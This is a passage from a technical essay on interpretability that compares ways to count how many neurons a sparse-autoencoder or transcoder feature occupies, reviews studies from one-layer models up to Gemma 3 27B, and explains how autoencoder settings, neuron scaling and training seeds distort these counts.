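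A kurtosis of 3, however, does not show that the axes are irrelevant. A feature with weights of equal size on exactly a third of the neurons and zeros elsewhere has a kurtosis about zero of exactly 3. A random rotation would destroy that pattern of zeros, so the direction depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues mention another exception, for activations. If every feature had its own neuron and the features' strengths followed a Gaussian distribution, the activations would have a kurtosis of 3 despite perfect alignment. They consider this unlikely for features that are usually absent.

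### One family of counts

N is the order-2 member of a family of counts based on shares of the summed absolute weights. Applied to shares of squared length instead, the same formula is

M_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

At q = ½, each pᵢ^½ is |wᵢ| and the outer exponent is 2, so the count is (Σ|wᵢ|)², which equals N for a direction of length one. At q = 2, the count is the participation ratio. An order is therefore meaningful only if we know which shares it refers to.

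Ecologists call these counts Hill numbers, with species in place of neurons and abundances in place of squared weights. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that rare species count as much as common ones at order 0 and are ignored at order infinity. Likewise, small weights in a feature direction have less influence as the order increases. Martino and Elvira point out that the count never rises with the order. It stays the same at every order only if all the non-zero weights have the same size.

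Two members of the family are defined as limits. As q approaches 1, the count becomes the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). For a random direction this is about 0.48n, a value that *Exploring Hilbert-Space Fragmentation on a Superconducting Processor* (2024) derives. As q approaches infinity, the count becomes 1/p_max, where p_max is the largest share. For a random direction, this count is a fraction of n that shrinks as n grows. A formula in *Chaos and ergodicity across the energy spectrum of interacting bosons* (2020) gives roughly n/(2 ln n) for very wide layers, and about 158 for 2,048 neurons if we include the formula's next term.

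The largest share, p_max, also limits the participation ratio, which lies between 1/p_max and 1/p_max². The upper limit follows because the entropy of order 2 is at most twice the entropy of order infinity, and taking exponentials turns the factor of two into a square. Martino and Elvira mistakenly give this limit as 2/p_max. If one neuron holds a tenth of the squared length and 2,047 others share the rest evenly, the participation ratio is 96, which is far above 2/p_max = 20 but below 1/p_max² = 100.

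### A case on which the measures disagree

Suppose a unit-length feature in a layer of 2,048 neurons has half its squared length on one neuron and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 2,047. The large weight is 0.71 and each of the others is about 0.016.

| Measure | One large weight and 2,047 small ones | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights (order 0) | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| N, from summed absolute weights (order ½) | 1,069 | 1,304 |
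| Exponential of the entropy (order 1) | 90 | 987 |
| Participation ratio (order 2) | 4 | 683 |
| Inverse of the largest share (order infinity) | 2 | 158 |
| Neurons needed for half the squared length | 1 | 254 |
| Neurons needed for nine tenths | 1,639 | 910 |
| Kurtosis about zero | 512 | 3 |

These figures are all correct, but they support opposite descriptions of the feature. N is only 18 per cent below the random value, which suggests that the feature is only weakly aligned with the neuron axes. The participation ratio of 4 suggests that it is confined to a handful of neurons. Measured by the number of neurons needed for nine tenths of the squared length, the feature is even more spread out than a random direction. This is because the large weight provides only half the squared length, and the other weights are so even that 1,638 of them are needed to provide the other 40 per cent required.

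The choice of measure should depend on its use. The largest share is useful for deciding whether one neuron can stand in for a feature. Here it is 50 per cent, so the neuron's axis has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the feature. The number of neurons needed to reach a stated share, such as nine tenths, is useful for deciding how many a circuit diagram must include to represent the direction accurately. N is suitable when the many small weights matter, and the participation ratio when only the large ones do. Kurtosis about zero contains the same information as the participation ratio, but its fixed baseline of 3 makes it convenient for testing whether a direction could be random.

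For the question of how much a layer's nonlinearity bends a feature, the relevant order turns out to lie between 1 and 2. If a feature with uneven positive weights enters a GELU layer at a small strength x and we read the output along the same direction, the earlier approximation for an even spread becomes

y ≈ x/2 + x² · Σwᵢ³ / √(2π).

The sum of cubes is Σpᵢ^(3/2), which equals 1/√M, where M is the count of order 3/2. In the example M is 7.7, so the layer's curvature along this feature is about the same as for a feature spread evenly over eight neurons. Using N instead of M would understate the curvature by a factor of 12, because nearly all of it comes from the one neuron with a large weight.

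Readers could detect a case like this from a top-k share together with one of the counts, but not from a single number. All the measures in the table, including N, ignore signs.

### Similar formulas for other quantities

Several papers on neural networks apply these formulas to something other than the weights of one direction. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count effective features instead of effective neurons. They run a sparse autoencoder over many inputs, add up how strongly each feature activates, and divide by the total for all features to get each feature's share. The exponential of the entropy of these shares is the effective number of features, and dividing it by the number of neurons gives features per neuron. In their illustration, a network with 1,000 interpretable features might have only 50 effective ones if most are rarely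 active.

Features per neuron and neurons per feature are not reciprocals. If a two-neuron layer has two equally active features, each on its own neuron, there is one effective feature per neuron and each feature has an N of 1. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees leaves one effective feature per neuron but raises each feature's N to 2.

An experiment by Bereska and colleagues suggests that the number of features per neuron can also fall while the number of neurons per feature rises. When they trained small networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, the effective number of features fell by up to half. They proposed that each feature had to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which left room for fewer features. They did not measure the number of neurons per feature, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

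The term "participation ratio" more often refers to a property of a whole set of activations. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define it as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the activations along their principal axes (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). This version measures how many dimensions the activations fill as the input changes. Rotating the layer does not affect it, so it can't detect neuron alignment. Chun and colleagues show that estimates from only a few inputs or neurons are badly biased, and they derive a correction. The participation ratio of a single decoder vector doesn't have this problem, because all of the vector's weights are known.

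Chun and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb for this version, that when the participation ratio is m, the m largest eigenvalues typically account for 70 to 80 per cent of the variance. A random feature direction roughly follows this rule, since the largest third of its weights accounts for 82 per cent of the squared length. But the rule is unreliable for learned directions. In the example with one large weight, the participation ratio is 4 and the four largest weights account for only 50 per cent of the squared length.

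## How many neurons learned features occupy

In early measurements on small models, most learned features were spread over many neurons, while a few per cent lay mainly on one. The most detailed figures come from *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (Nanda, 2023), which studied a one-layer language model. In newer work on models with up to 27 billion parameters, neuron-aligned features are also a minority of the dictionary, but they account for a large part of its activity.

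### A one-layer model with 2,048 neurons

Nanda's model, gelu-1l, has one MLP layer of 2,048 GELU neurons and was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 features. Nanda excluded the roughly 60 per cent that were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, because they were hard to interpret and contributed little to the reconstruction. For each of the remaining features, roughly 6,500 in total, Nanda calculated how much of the decoder vector's squared length came from its largest weight and how much came from the next nine, and sorted the features into three classes.

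| Class | Definition | Share of features | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Largest weight above 35%, next nine together below 10% | 3.9% | 260 |
| Roughly ten neurons | All other features | 4.0% | 260 |
| Dense | Ten largest weights together below 35% | 92.1% | 6,000 |

The class names sound stricter than the definitions are. A feature with 36 per cent of its squared length on one neuron and 5 per cent on the next nine belongs to the first class, although 59 per cent lies on the other 2,038 neurons and its cosine similarity to the first neuron's axis is only 0.6. A feature with 80 per cent on one neuron and 12 per cent on the next nine has a similarity of 0.89 but belongs to the second class. The 3.9 per cent is therefore not the share of features that a single neuron could replace.

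Nanda had expected features to be concentrated in fewer neurons, partly because only some neurons fire strongly on any given token. Small groups of neurons should therefore be useful entries in the autoencoder's dictionary.

Almost every feature, including the dense ones, nevertheless had a higher kurtosis than a random direction. These two results are compatible because a feature can have a top-ten share far above a random direction's and still count as dense. For example, a feature might have 3 per cent of its squared length on each of ten neurons and the other 70 per cent spread over the rest of the layer with Gaussian weights. Its top-ten share would be 30 per cent, so it would count as dense.

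| Measure | This feature | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten share | 30% | 5% |
| Kurtosis about zero | 20 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 103 | 683 |
| Neurons needed for nine tenths of squared length | about 785 | 910 |

A kurtosis of 20 rules out chance, but reproducing the direction accurately would still take hundreds of neurons.

A bug in Nanda's code let the lengths of the decoder vectors drift from one. Shares and kurtosis don't depend on length, so the drift did not distort them directly, but it may have affected what the autoencoder learned. Nanda also warned that the learned directions might be noisy versions of sparser ones.

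Six of the first eight features Nanda looked at seemed interpretable, and some interpretable features were fairly dense. One feature, which responded to headlines and title case, was dominated by a single neuron. Nanda did not test whether concentrated features are easier to interpret in general.

### A neuron that leads 475 features

In *How polysemantic can one neuron be?*, Anders (2024) plotted the same two shares for a two-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple computer-generated stories. The autoencoder had 32,768 features and took its input from the second MLP layer. The plot looked much like Nanda's, and the highest kurtosis values exceeded 3,000. In a layer of a few thousand neurons, a feature with kurtosis that high must lie almost entirely on one or two neurons.

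Anders also split the features by how often they were active. Only features active on more than one token in 1,000 had most of their squared length on one or a few neurons. This matches the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where neurons mixed more features as the features became rarer.

Anders then found the neuron with the largest weight for each feature. Kurtosis calculated about zero can't exceed the number of neurons, so this layer must have more than 3,000 neurons, and the average neuron has the largest weight for fewer than 11 features. Neuron 703 has the largest weight for 475, over 40 times the average.

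A neuron can have the largest weight in a feature without being close to aligned with it, because some neuron must have the largest weight even in a random direction. In most of the features Anders examined, the ten largest weights accounted for less than half of the squared length.

Among the features whose largest component is on neuron 703, Anders labelled about 100 with the largest activations and the 50 most aligned with the neuron. The first group had little of its squared length on neuron 703 and was fairly easy to label, while the second was harder. This is weak evidence that aligned features are less interpretable, since it comes from informal labelling around one unusual neuron. Anders also chose the first group for its large activations, which may make features easier to label regardless of alignment.

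Nanda's features may also share some neurons more than others. In a comment on Nanda's post, a reader reported that the squared dot products between features that were not ultra-rare average about 0.002, four times the value for random directions. An excess remained after the reader removed the concentrated features. Features that rely on the same neurons would produce this kind of overlap, but so would groups of features with related meanings.

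### Comparing activations instead of weights

Bricken and colleagues instead tested whether any neuron responded to the same text as the feature, for a few features in their one-layer model with 512 ReLU neurons. They also examined the weights of the feature for Arabic script, 27 of which were at least 0.1 in absolute value. A random direction would have about 12, give or take 3 or 4, because 0.1 is 2.26 standard deviations from zero in a layer of this size.

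This count still puts only loose limits on how concentrated the Arabic feature is. Each of the 27 weights accounts for at least 1 per cent of the squared length, so together they account for at least 27 per cent. The 27 largest weights of a random direction would account for about 29 per cent. The Arabic feature's largest weight could account for anything from 1 to 74 per cent.

The signs of the weights are more informative. The three largest in magnitude were all negative. Because a ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, these weights mean that the feature lowers those three neurons from the level set by the constant term and the other features. Someone who looked only for neurons that fire on Arabic text would miss this part of the feature. Bricken and colleagues had first searched for such neurons, and found only one with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples. One of those examples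 was in Arabic and 18 were in English.

To find the best match, they correlated the feature's activations with those of every neuron over about 40 million tokens. They trusted this more than picking the neuron with the largest weight, because in earlier experiments correlation had occasionally found a similar-looking neuron that the weights had missed, perhaps since neurons work at different scales. They applied the test to three more features, for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). For comparison, the table's last column gives each feature's correlation with the most similar feature from a second model that differed only in its random seed.

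| Feature | Best-correlated neuron | What the neuron responds to | Correlation with the neuron | Correlation with a feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 489 | Various non-English languages | Low | 0.91 |
| DNA | 67 | Mostly text other than DNA | Not stated | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 470 | Base64, code, HTML labels, parts of URLs | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 489 | Various non-English languages | 0.1 | 0.92 |

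The base64 and Hebrew features each matched a feature from a separately trained model far better than they matched any neuron in their own model. The DNA feature's largest weight was on neuron 227, but none of the examples that activated that neuron most strongly contained DNA.

A low correlation does not imply that a feature is spread over many neurons, however. Suppose a feature of strength f adds w·f to a neuron's activation and everything else adds an independent amount g. The correlation between the feature and the neuron is then

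wσ_f / √(w²σ_f² + σ_g²),

where σ_f and σ_g are the standard deviations of f and g. A busy neuron has a large σ_g, which lowers the correlation whatever the feature's direction. For example, suppose two equally strong on-off features both lie entirely on one neuron, and one is present on 0.1 per cent of tokens and the other on 2.4 per cent. The rarer feature is perfectly aligned with the neuron, but its correlation with it is only 0.2.

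A feature can also correlate perfectly with single neurons while occupying many of them. If a hundred neurons respond equally to one feature and to nothing else, each has a correlation of 1 with it but holds only 1 per cent of its squared length. Correlation measures how well one neuron's activity predicts the feature's. It supports the conclusion that no single neuron could replace these four features, but it doesn't measure how many neurons they occupy.

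Bricken and colleagues also chose the four features because their contexts were easy to define by the characters they contain. Such contexts can be very rare. Arabic script, for example, makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. If alignment depends on frequency, these features are probably less aligned with neurons than most.

### The 82 per cent figure for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran the correlation test on a random sample of features from a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their autoencoder had about a million features and was applied to the residual stream halfway through the model. They correlated each sampled feature with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also compared some features with their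 best-matching neurons by hand and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

Templeton and colleagues took this as evidence that the autoencoder had found something other than the model's neurons. Critics of that reading argue that a correlation of 0.3 shows features are tied to particular neurons much more closely than unrelated variables would be. For independent Gaussian data, the largest of m correlations measured over T tokens is roughly √(2 ln m / T), which is 0.016 for 250,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens.

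The Gaussian baseline is too low for this purpose, because features are usually inactive and neurons sometimes are too. In an extreme case, a feature is active on ten tokens and a neuron fires on just one of them, yet their correlation is 0.32. A feature and a neuron that both respond to computer code would also correlate without having much else in common. A fairer baseline would use random directions in the residual stream, thresholded to be active as rarely as the features.

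The two readings don't really conflict. A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in the feature's activation, which can be well above chance and still far too little for the neuron to substitute for the feature. If the sample was representative, the remaining 18 per cent amounts to nearly 190,000 features in this dictionary that have a neuron with a correlation above 0.3. The published figure does not show how far above 0.3 those correlations are.

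These features are directions in the residual stream, so they have no weights over neurons, and we can't compute their effective number of neurons or top-k shares. Each feature may also depend on several MLP and attention layers.

### Transcoders on larger models

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison and covers 13 openly released transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Each feature therefore has an encoder vector in the layer's input space and a decoder vector in its output space, which we can compare with the input and output weights, respectively, of individual neurons.

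The models have gated layers, in which a neuron's activation is σ(g)·u, where g and u are the dot products of the input with a gate vector and an up vector. The neuron responds most to the sum of these two vectors when its activation is large and positive, and to the up vector minus the gate vector when its activation is large and negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation.

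They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding vectors of the same neuron. At a similarity of 0.6, the neuron's direction accounts for 36 per cent of the feature vector's squared length, which is close to Nanda's 35 per cent. But the two measures differ because Nanda's neurons are perpendicular axes, so their shares add up to 100 per cent. In Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's open models, the output vectors of 10,240 neurons share 2,560 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular and a feature can be similar to several neurons at once. The best match for a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.08, so chance is not a concern at this threshold.

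The table gives results for the Gemma 3 models, measured two thirds of the way through each model with a threshold of 0.6. All four transcoders have 262,144 features.

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
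| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

The two percentages differ so much because neuron features are active far more often than others. In the 4B model, about 175,000 features were active at least once in the test, and about 23,000 of them were neuron features. To produce 64 per cent of the activations, the average neuron feature must have been active about 12 times as often as the average other feature. Anders saw the same link between frequency and alignment in the TinyStories model.

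The share of the dictionary made up of neuron features depends on the dictionary's size, so it is a poor guide to the model. One feature for each sign of each neuron would fill 5, 8, 12 and 16 per cent of the four dictionaries. The increase across the first three models is therefore largely what we would expect from the growing number of neurons. But in the largest model, the transcoder has more than two neuron features for each sign of each neuron.

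Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With a threshold of 0.7, they found about 8,100 neuron features among 32,000 features and 11,500 among a million. Neuron features therefore fell from 25 per cent of the dictionary to 1 per cent in the same model. Nanda's 3.9 per cent might also have differed with an autoencoder of another size.

Only a minority of features match a neuron, but together they match most of the neurons in this layer. In the 32,000-feature transcoder, 78 per cent of the layer's neurons had at least one feature whose decoder matched them at 0.7 or above. The figure rose to 93 per cent at 256,000 features and did not rise further.

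Alignment also varies with depth. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost no activations in the early layers but more than half from the middle onwards. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, they accounted for an average of 53 per cent of activations over the second half of the model in Gemma 3 4B, 55 per cent in Gemma 3 27B, 34 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 14 per cent in Qwen 3 1.7B. The 82.8 per cent in the table is for a single layer and a looser threshold.

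The type of transcoder matters about as much. TopK transcoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, while JumpReLU transcoders give each feature its own learned activation threshold. On the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, with the same cut-off of 0.7, neuron features made up about 20 per cent of activations in a TopK transcoder with 256,000 features and about 47 per cent in JumpReLU transcoders. The training procedures differed in other ways, so the activation rule may not explain the whole gap.

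Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained sparse autoencoders on that layer's output, which allows a closer comparison with the earlier studies. In these autoencoders, 4.4 per cent of features matched a neuron's output vector at 0.5 or above, and those features accounted for 19 per cent of activations, so the pattern is not limited to transcoders.

Their results for a mixture-of-experts model differed. Such a model divides each MLP layer into groups of neurons and uses only a few groups for each token. In one layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, 16 per cent of transcoder features were neuron features, but they covered only about a quarter of the layer's 131,584 neurons. Many leading open models have this design, so they may not share the high coverage found in Gemma 3 4B.

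### Features built from a few neurons

A feature that fails the single-neuron test can still depend on just a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski give an example from Gemma 3 4B, which they asked to translate the Russian word for "red". Three relevant neurons were active, and none responded only to "red". One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

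A transcoder for this layer had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The researchers approximated each feature's decoder vector by combining the output vectors of four neurons, with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78 to the originals. The four neurons therefore account for 72 and 61 per cent of the squared length, while the best single neuron for each feature accounts for 53 and 34 per cent. So neurons that each have several meanings can combine to produce a direction with a single, clear meaning.

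The researchers chose this example after noticing it, and other hand-picked features tend to match single neurons. They looked at features that track how far along a line of text a token is, which a model can use to predict line breaks. Of the eight clearest examples in one layer, seven followed the response of a single neuron. With a looser filter across all layers, only 27 of 142 features (19 per cent) passed the test for alignment with a neuron. Bricken and colleagues picked four features and found no matching neuron for any of them, so a few clear examples can support either conclusion about whether features align with single neurons.

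### What a typical feature looks like

The proportion of neuron features depends on whether one counts features or activations. In the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, neuron features make up about 13 per cent of the features that are ever active, but account for 64 per cent of activations. The percentages from Nanda and from Templeton and colleagues count each feature once, so they describe the dictionary well but may understate how much of a layer's activity single neurons can account for.

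The typical feature in each of these studies is not aligned with a single neuron by the first definition, but it is not independent of the neurons either. Nanda's kurtosis results establish this dependence for the one-layer model. For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron whose weights were closest to each feature and checked whether it was among the layer's 128 most active neurons when the feature was active. In one of their TopK transcoders, the neuron was in that group 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. That transcoder has too few neuron features for them alone to explain the result.

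How many neurons a typical feature occupies is much less certain. Nanda's "dense" class covers 92 per cent of the features in the study, but its definition allows a wide range. The ten largest weights of a dense feature hold less than 35 per cent of its squared length, so no later weight can hold more than 3.5 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent takes at least 26 neurons. A feature spread evenly over the whole layer needs 1,844. A random direction needs 910, so a dense feature could be far more or far less concentrated than a random one.

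A full distribution would settle this for the one-layer model. For each feature, it would give the number of neurons needed to reach 90 per cent of the squared length, the effective number of neurons and the participation ratio. Calculating these requires only the decoder weights, which Nanda released for two autoencoders. The larger models would first need autoencoders trained on their neurons' activations, since the features of a transcoder or a residual-stream autoencoder have no weights over neurons.

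## Whether the measured spread belongs to the model or to the autoencoder

Most counts of neurons per feature come from vectors an autoencoder learned. Those vectors also depend on the autoencoder's settings, its starting weights and the scale of each neuron's activations. Any of these can change the effective number of neurons, N, while the language model stays the same.

### Encoder or decoder

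When features overlap, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ, so they can have different values of N. For example, if two features have decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), detecting each without interference from the other requires an encoder vector that is a multiple of (1, −0.75) for the first and of (0, 1) for the second.

| Feature | N of the decoder vector | N of the encoder vector |
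|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.96 |
| Second | 1.96 | 1 |

Measuring the encoder vector can therefore make a feature look more or less spread out than it is. If the feature lies on a single neuron, the error can only make it look more spread out.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, worked out the balance that an encoder has to strike. Let wᵢ be feature i's encoder vector, bᵢ its offset, dⱼ the decoder vectors, zⱼ the strengths of the active features and r the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Then

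(wᵢ·dᵢ − 1)zᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ + bᵢ + wᵢ·r = 0, where the sum runs over the other active features.

The sum is the interference. An autoencoder can reduce it by turning wᵢ away from the other decoder vectors, or offset it with bᵢ. Some autoencoders force each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be equal. If their length is also fixed at one and there is no offset, training pushes the vectors of features that are active together towards right angles, so the interference distorts the decoder vectors instead. In the example above, such an autoencoder could rebuild every positive combination of the two features from (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second feature would look perfectly aligned.

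The cosine similarities between encoder and decoder vectors in Nanda's model had a median of 0.5 and a second, smaller peak near 0.75. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean of 0.57 and lower values for features that overlap more with another feature, as the interference explanation predicts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found high similarity in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, so the gap is not universal. Computing N for both vectors shows how much it depends on which one is used.

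### The scale of each neuron

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes N without changing the network's function. If the first neuron's activations become ten times as large, the feature (0.6, 0.8) becomes (6, 0.8) and N falls from 1.96 to 1.26. Tripling the second neuron's activations turns the feature (0.96, 0.28) into (0.96, 0.84) and raises N from 1.54 to 1.99.

Neurons in gated layers can be rescaled this way whatever their nonlinearity, but ungated GELU neurons can't. A gated neuron's activation is proportional to the output of one of its two up-projections, so scaling that projection scales the activation by the same factor.

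The remedy is to divide each of the feature's weights by the typical activation of the corresponding neuron, such as its root mean square over a large sample of text. If both neurons in the first example had a typical activation of 1 before the rescaling, their typical activations are 10 and 1 afterwards, and dividing (6, 0.8) by these gives (0.6, 0.8) again. A neuron that is almost never active needs separate treatment, because dividing by its tiny typical activation would inflate a negligible weight.

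This correction also changes what N measures. If the two neurons' typical activations were originally 3 and 1, (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.2, 0.8), and N falls from 1.96 to 1.47. Multiplying each weight by the length of the neuron's output weight vector also cancels the arbitrary scale, but it weights neurons by their effect on the residual stream instead of by their usual activity.

It is better to rescale the activations before training the autoencoder than after. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same relative error on the first neuron adds a hundred times as much to the squared error. The autoencoder will fit the first neuron more closely and may learn different features, which a later correction can't undo.

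Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related problem in the Gemma 3 models, which multiply each coordinate of an MLP layer's output by a learned factor. In many layers, a few neurons or features aligned with these factors dominated the comparison between transcoder and layer until the researchers divided the factors out.

### Directions that later layers ignore

The 2,048 neurons in Nanda's model feed a residual stream with 512 dimensions, so the down-projection sends at least 1,536 dimensions of activation space to zero. Adding a vector from this null space to a feature direction can change N without changing the layer's output. For example, if two neurons have identical output weights, the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same effect on every later layer, but N is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

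An autoencoder trained on neuron activations has to reconstruct even the part in the null space, which the model doesn't use, because its loss counts errors in all directions equally. A random direction has 75 per cent of its squared length in the null space, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Nanda found that the learned vectors also had a significant part there, but the share varied far more between features than it would between random directions.

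Removing the part of a feature that the down-projection ignores, then measuring what is left, can make an aligned feature look spread out. Suppose the down-projection reads a random 512-dimensional subspace and a feature lies on exactly one neuron. After the ignored part is removed, only a quarter of the remaining squared length is on that neuron. The rest is spread over all the others, and N rises from 1 to about 1,000.

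A better check is to look for the most concentrated vector that has the same effect as the feature. We can do this by minimizing the sum of absolute weights over all vectors that the down-projection maps to the same output. At least one solution always has at most 512 non-zero weights, even when the original direction is random, so the random baseline has to go through the same search. Shabalin and Piotrowski did something similar when they approximated two features for "red" with the output vectors of four neurons each.

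Which vector to measure depends on the question. The full decoder vector shows which neurons are active when the feature is present, while the most concentrated vector with the same output shows how few neurons could have produced it. Training the autoencoder on the MLP output, as Nanda suggested, avoids the wasted capacity, but the decoder vectors are then no longer expressed in the neuron axes.

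### Small errors in a learned direction

Autoencoders train on limited data for a limited time, so their vectors contain errors. An error in a random direction adds a small weight to every neuron, and N is especially sensitive to small weights. The table shows the effect on two features in a layer of 2,048 neurons, one whose true direction lies on a single neuron and one whose true direction is spread evenly over 100.

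| Error's share of squared length | One neuron: N | One neuron: participation ratio | 100 neurons: N | 100 neurons: participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 21 | 1.0 | 179 | 102 |
| 5% | 82 | 1.1 | 304 | 109 |
| 10% | 153 | 1.2 | 414 | 119 |
| 25% | 358 | 1.8 | 667 | 160 |

Errors of this kind push N towards 1,304, the value for a random direction, but barely affect the participation ratio. A high N with a low participation ratio is therefore a warning sign of such errors, although a real feature could also have both.

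Two training runs that differ only in their random seed give an estimate of the error. If both runs find the same feature and their errors are independent, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is one minus the error's share. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) matched features from two runs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. The average similarity was 0.96 for very frequent features, 0.84 for the largest group and 0.51 for very rare ones. If the same figures held for our layer of 2,048 neurons, features that each lay on exactly one neuron would have a measured N of about 60, 240 and 670. These values are rough, because the low averages probably include pairs that weren't the same feature.

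Errors could thus make rare features look more spread out than frequent ones even if all of them lay on single neurons. But errors of the size implied by a similarity of 0.74 between runs are too small to explain Anders's finding that only fairly frequent features were concentrated. Anders measured the share of squared length on the largest weights, which is much less sensitive to error. At that similarity, a one-neuron feature would still have about 74 per cent of its squared length on its neuron.

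The same reasoning applies to the 92 per cent of features that Nanda classed as dense. Errors would have to make up about two thirds of a feature's squared length for it to be classed as dense when it really lies on one neuron. Decoder vectors for that feature from two runs would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3, which is easy to check. So ordinary estimation error could badly distort N for these features, but it could explain their classification only if their vectors were mostly noise.

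### Mixed features and the sparsity setting

Other errors are systematic. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the effect of L0, the average number of features that an autoencoder activates per input. They built artificial data from five perpendicular features, with two present on average and one tending to appear with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Its vectors for the other four features each gained a component of the feature they were correlated with, and that component was negative when the correlation was negative.

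This mixing lowers the loss because an autoencoder that can activate too few features reconstructs more of the input when each feature includes part of the others that usually occur with it. In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an autoencoder limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many features intact.

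Mixing usually raises N. If 51 features each have their own neuron and one of them picks up a tenth of each of the others, its N rises from 1 to 24, while its participation ratio rises only to 2.2. Mixing can also lower N, since adding the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) gives a vector that lies on a single neuron. Because mixing lowers the loss, different seeds are likely to produce similar mixtures, so agreement between runs does not rule out mixing.

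Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a different check. Most features are absent from any given input, so a decoder vector that doesn't mix features should usually have a dot product near zero with the activations. They compute these products for all features, sort them and take a value from well below the top. In the artificial data, this value was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one that did best in probing tests. They conclude that the L0 of most commonly used autoencoders is too low. If so, mixing has probably inflated the measured spread of many features. But the artificial features were perpendicular, and features in superposition have non-zero dot products even without mixing, so the check is less conclusive for real models.

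### Features that appear in only one run

Many features don't reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and matched features one to one between runs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In autoencoders for MLP outputs, 42 per cent of features were shared in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

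Song and colleagues are more optimistic, having found an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched decoder vectors from TopK autoencoders. Much of the difference may arise because they averaged similarities instead of applying a threshold, used a dictionary half the size and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

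Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. When Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 dictionary entries for 80 artificial features, each run matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but the runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare entries, several vectors can match the same feature well, and different runs can learn different ones.

Agreement between seeds also does not prove that a direction is meaningful. Nanda excluded features that were almost never active. Their encoder vectors nearly all pointed the same way, and a second seed produced almost the same direction (similarity 0.96). Nanda could not find a meaning for this direction, and the features' decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. A reader suggested that these features were dying out and that training had pushed them all towards the direction that activates least often.

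Features that align with neurons recur across training runs much more often than other features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's autoencoders for the MLP output of Gemma 3 4B, 83 per cent of the features aligned with a neuron's output vector reappeared in a second run, compared with 1.2 per cent of the others. In their transcoders with 32,000 features, the figures were about 94 and 9 per cent. Part of this gap arises because neuron-aligned features are active more often, and frequently active features are more likely to recur.

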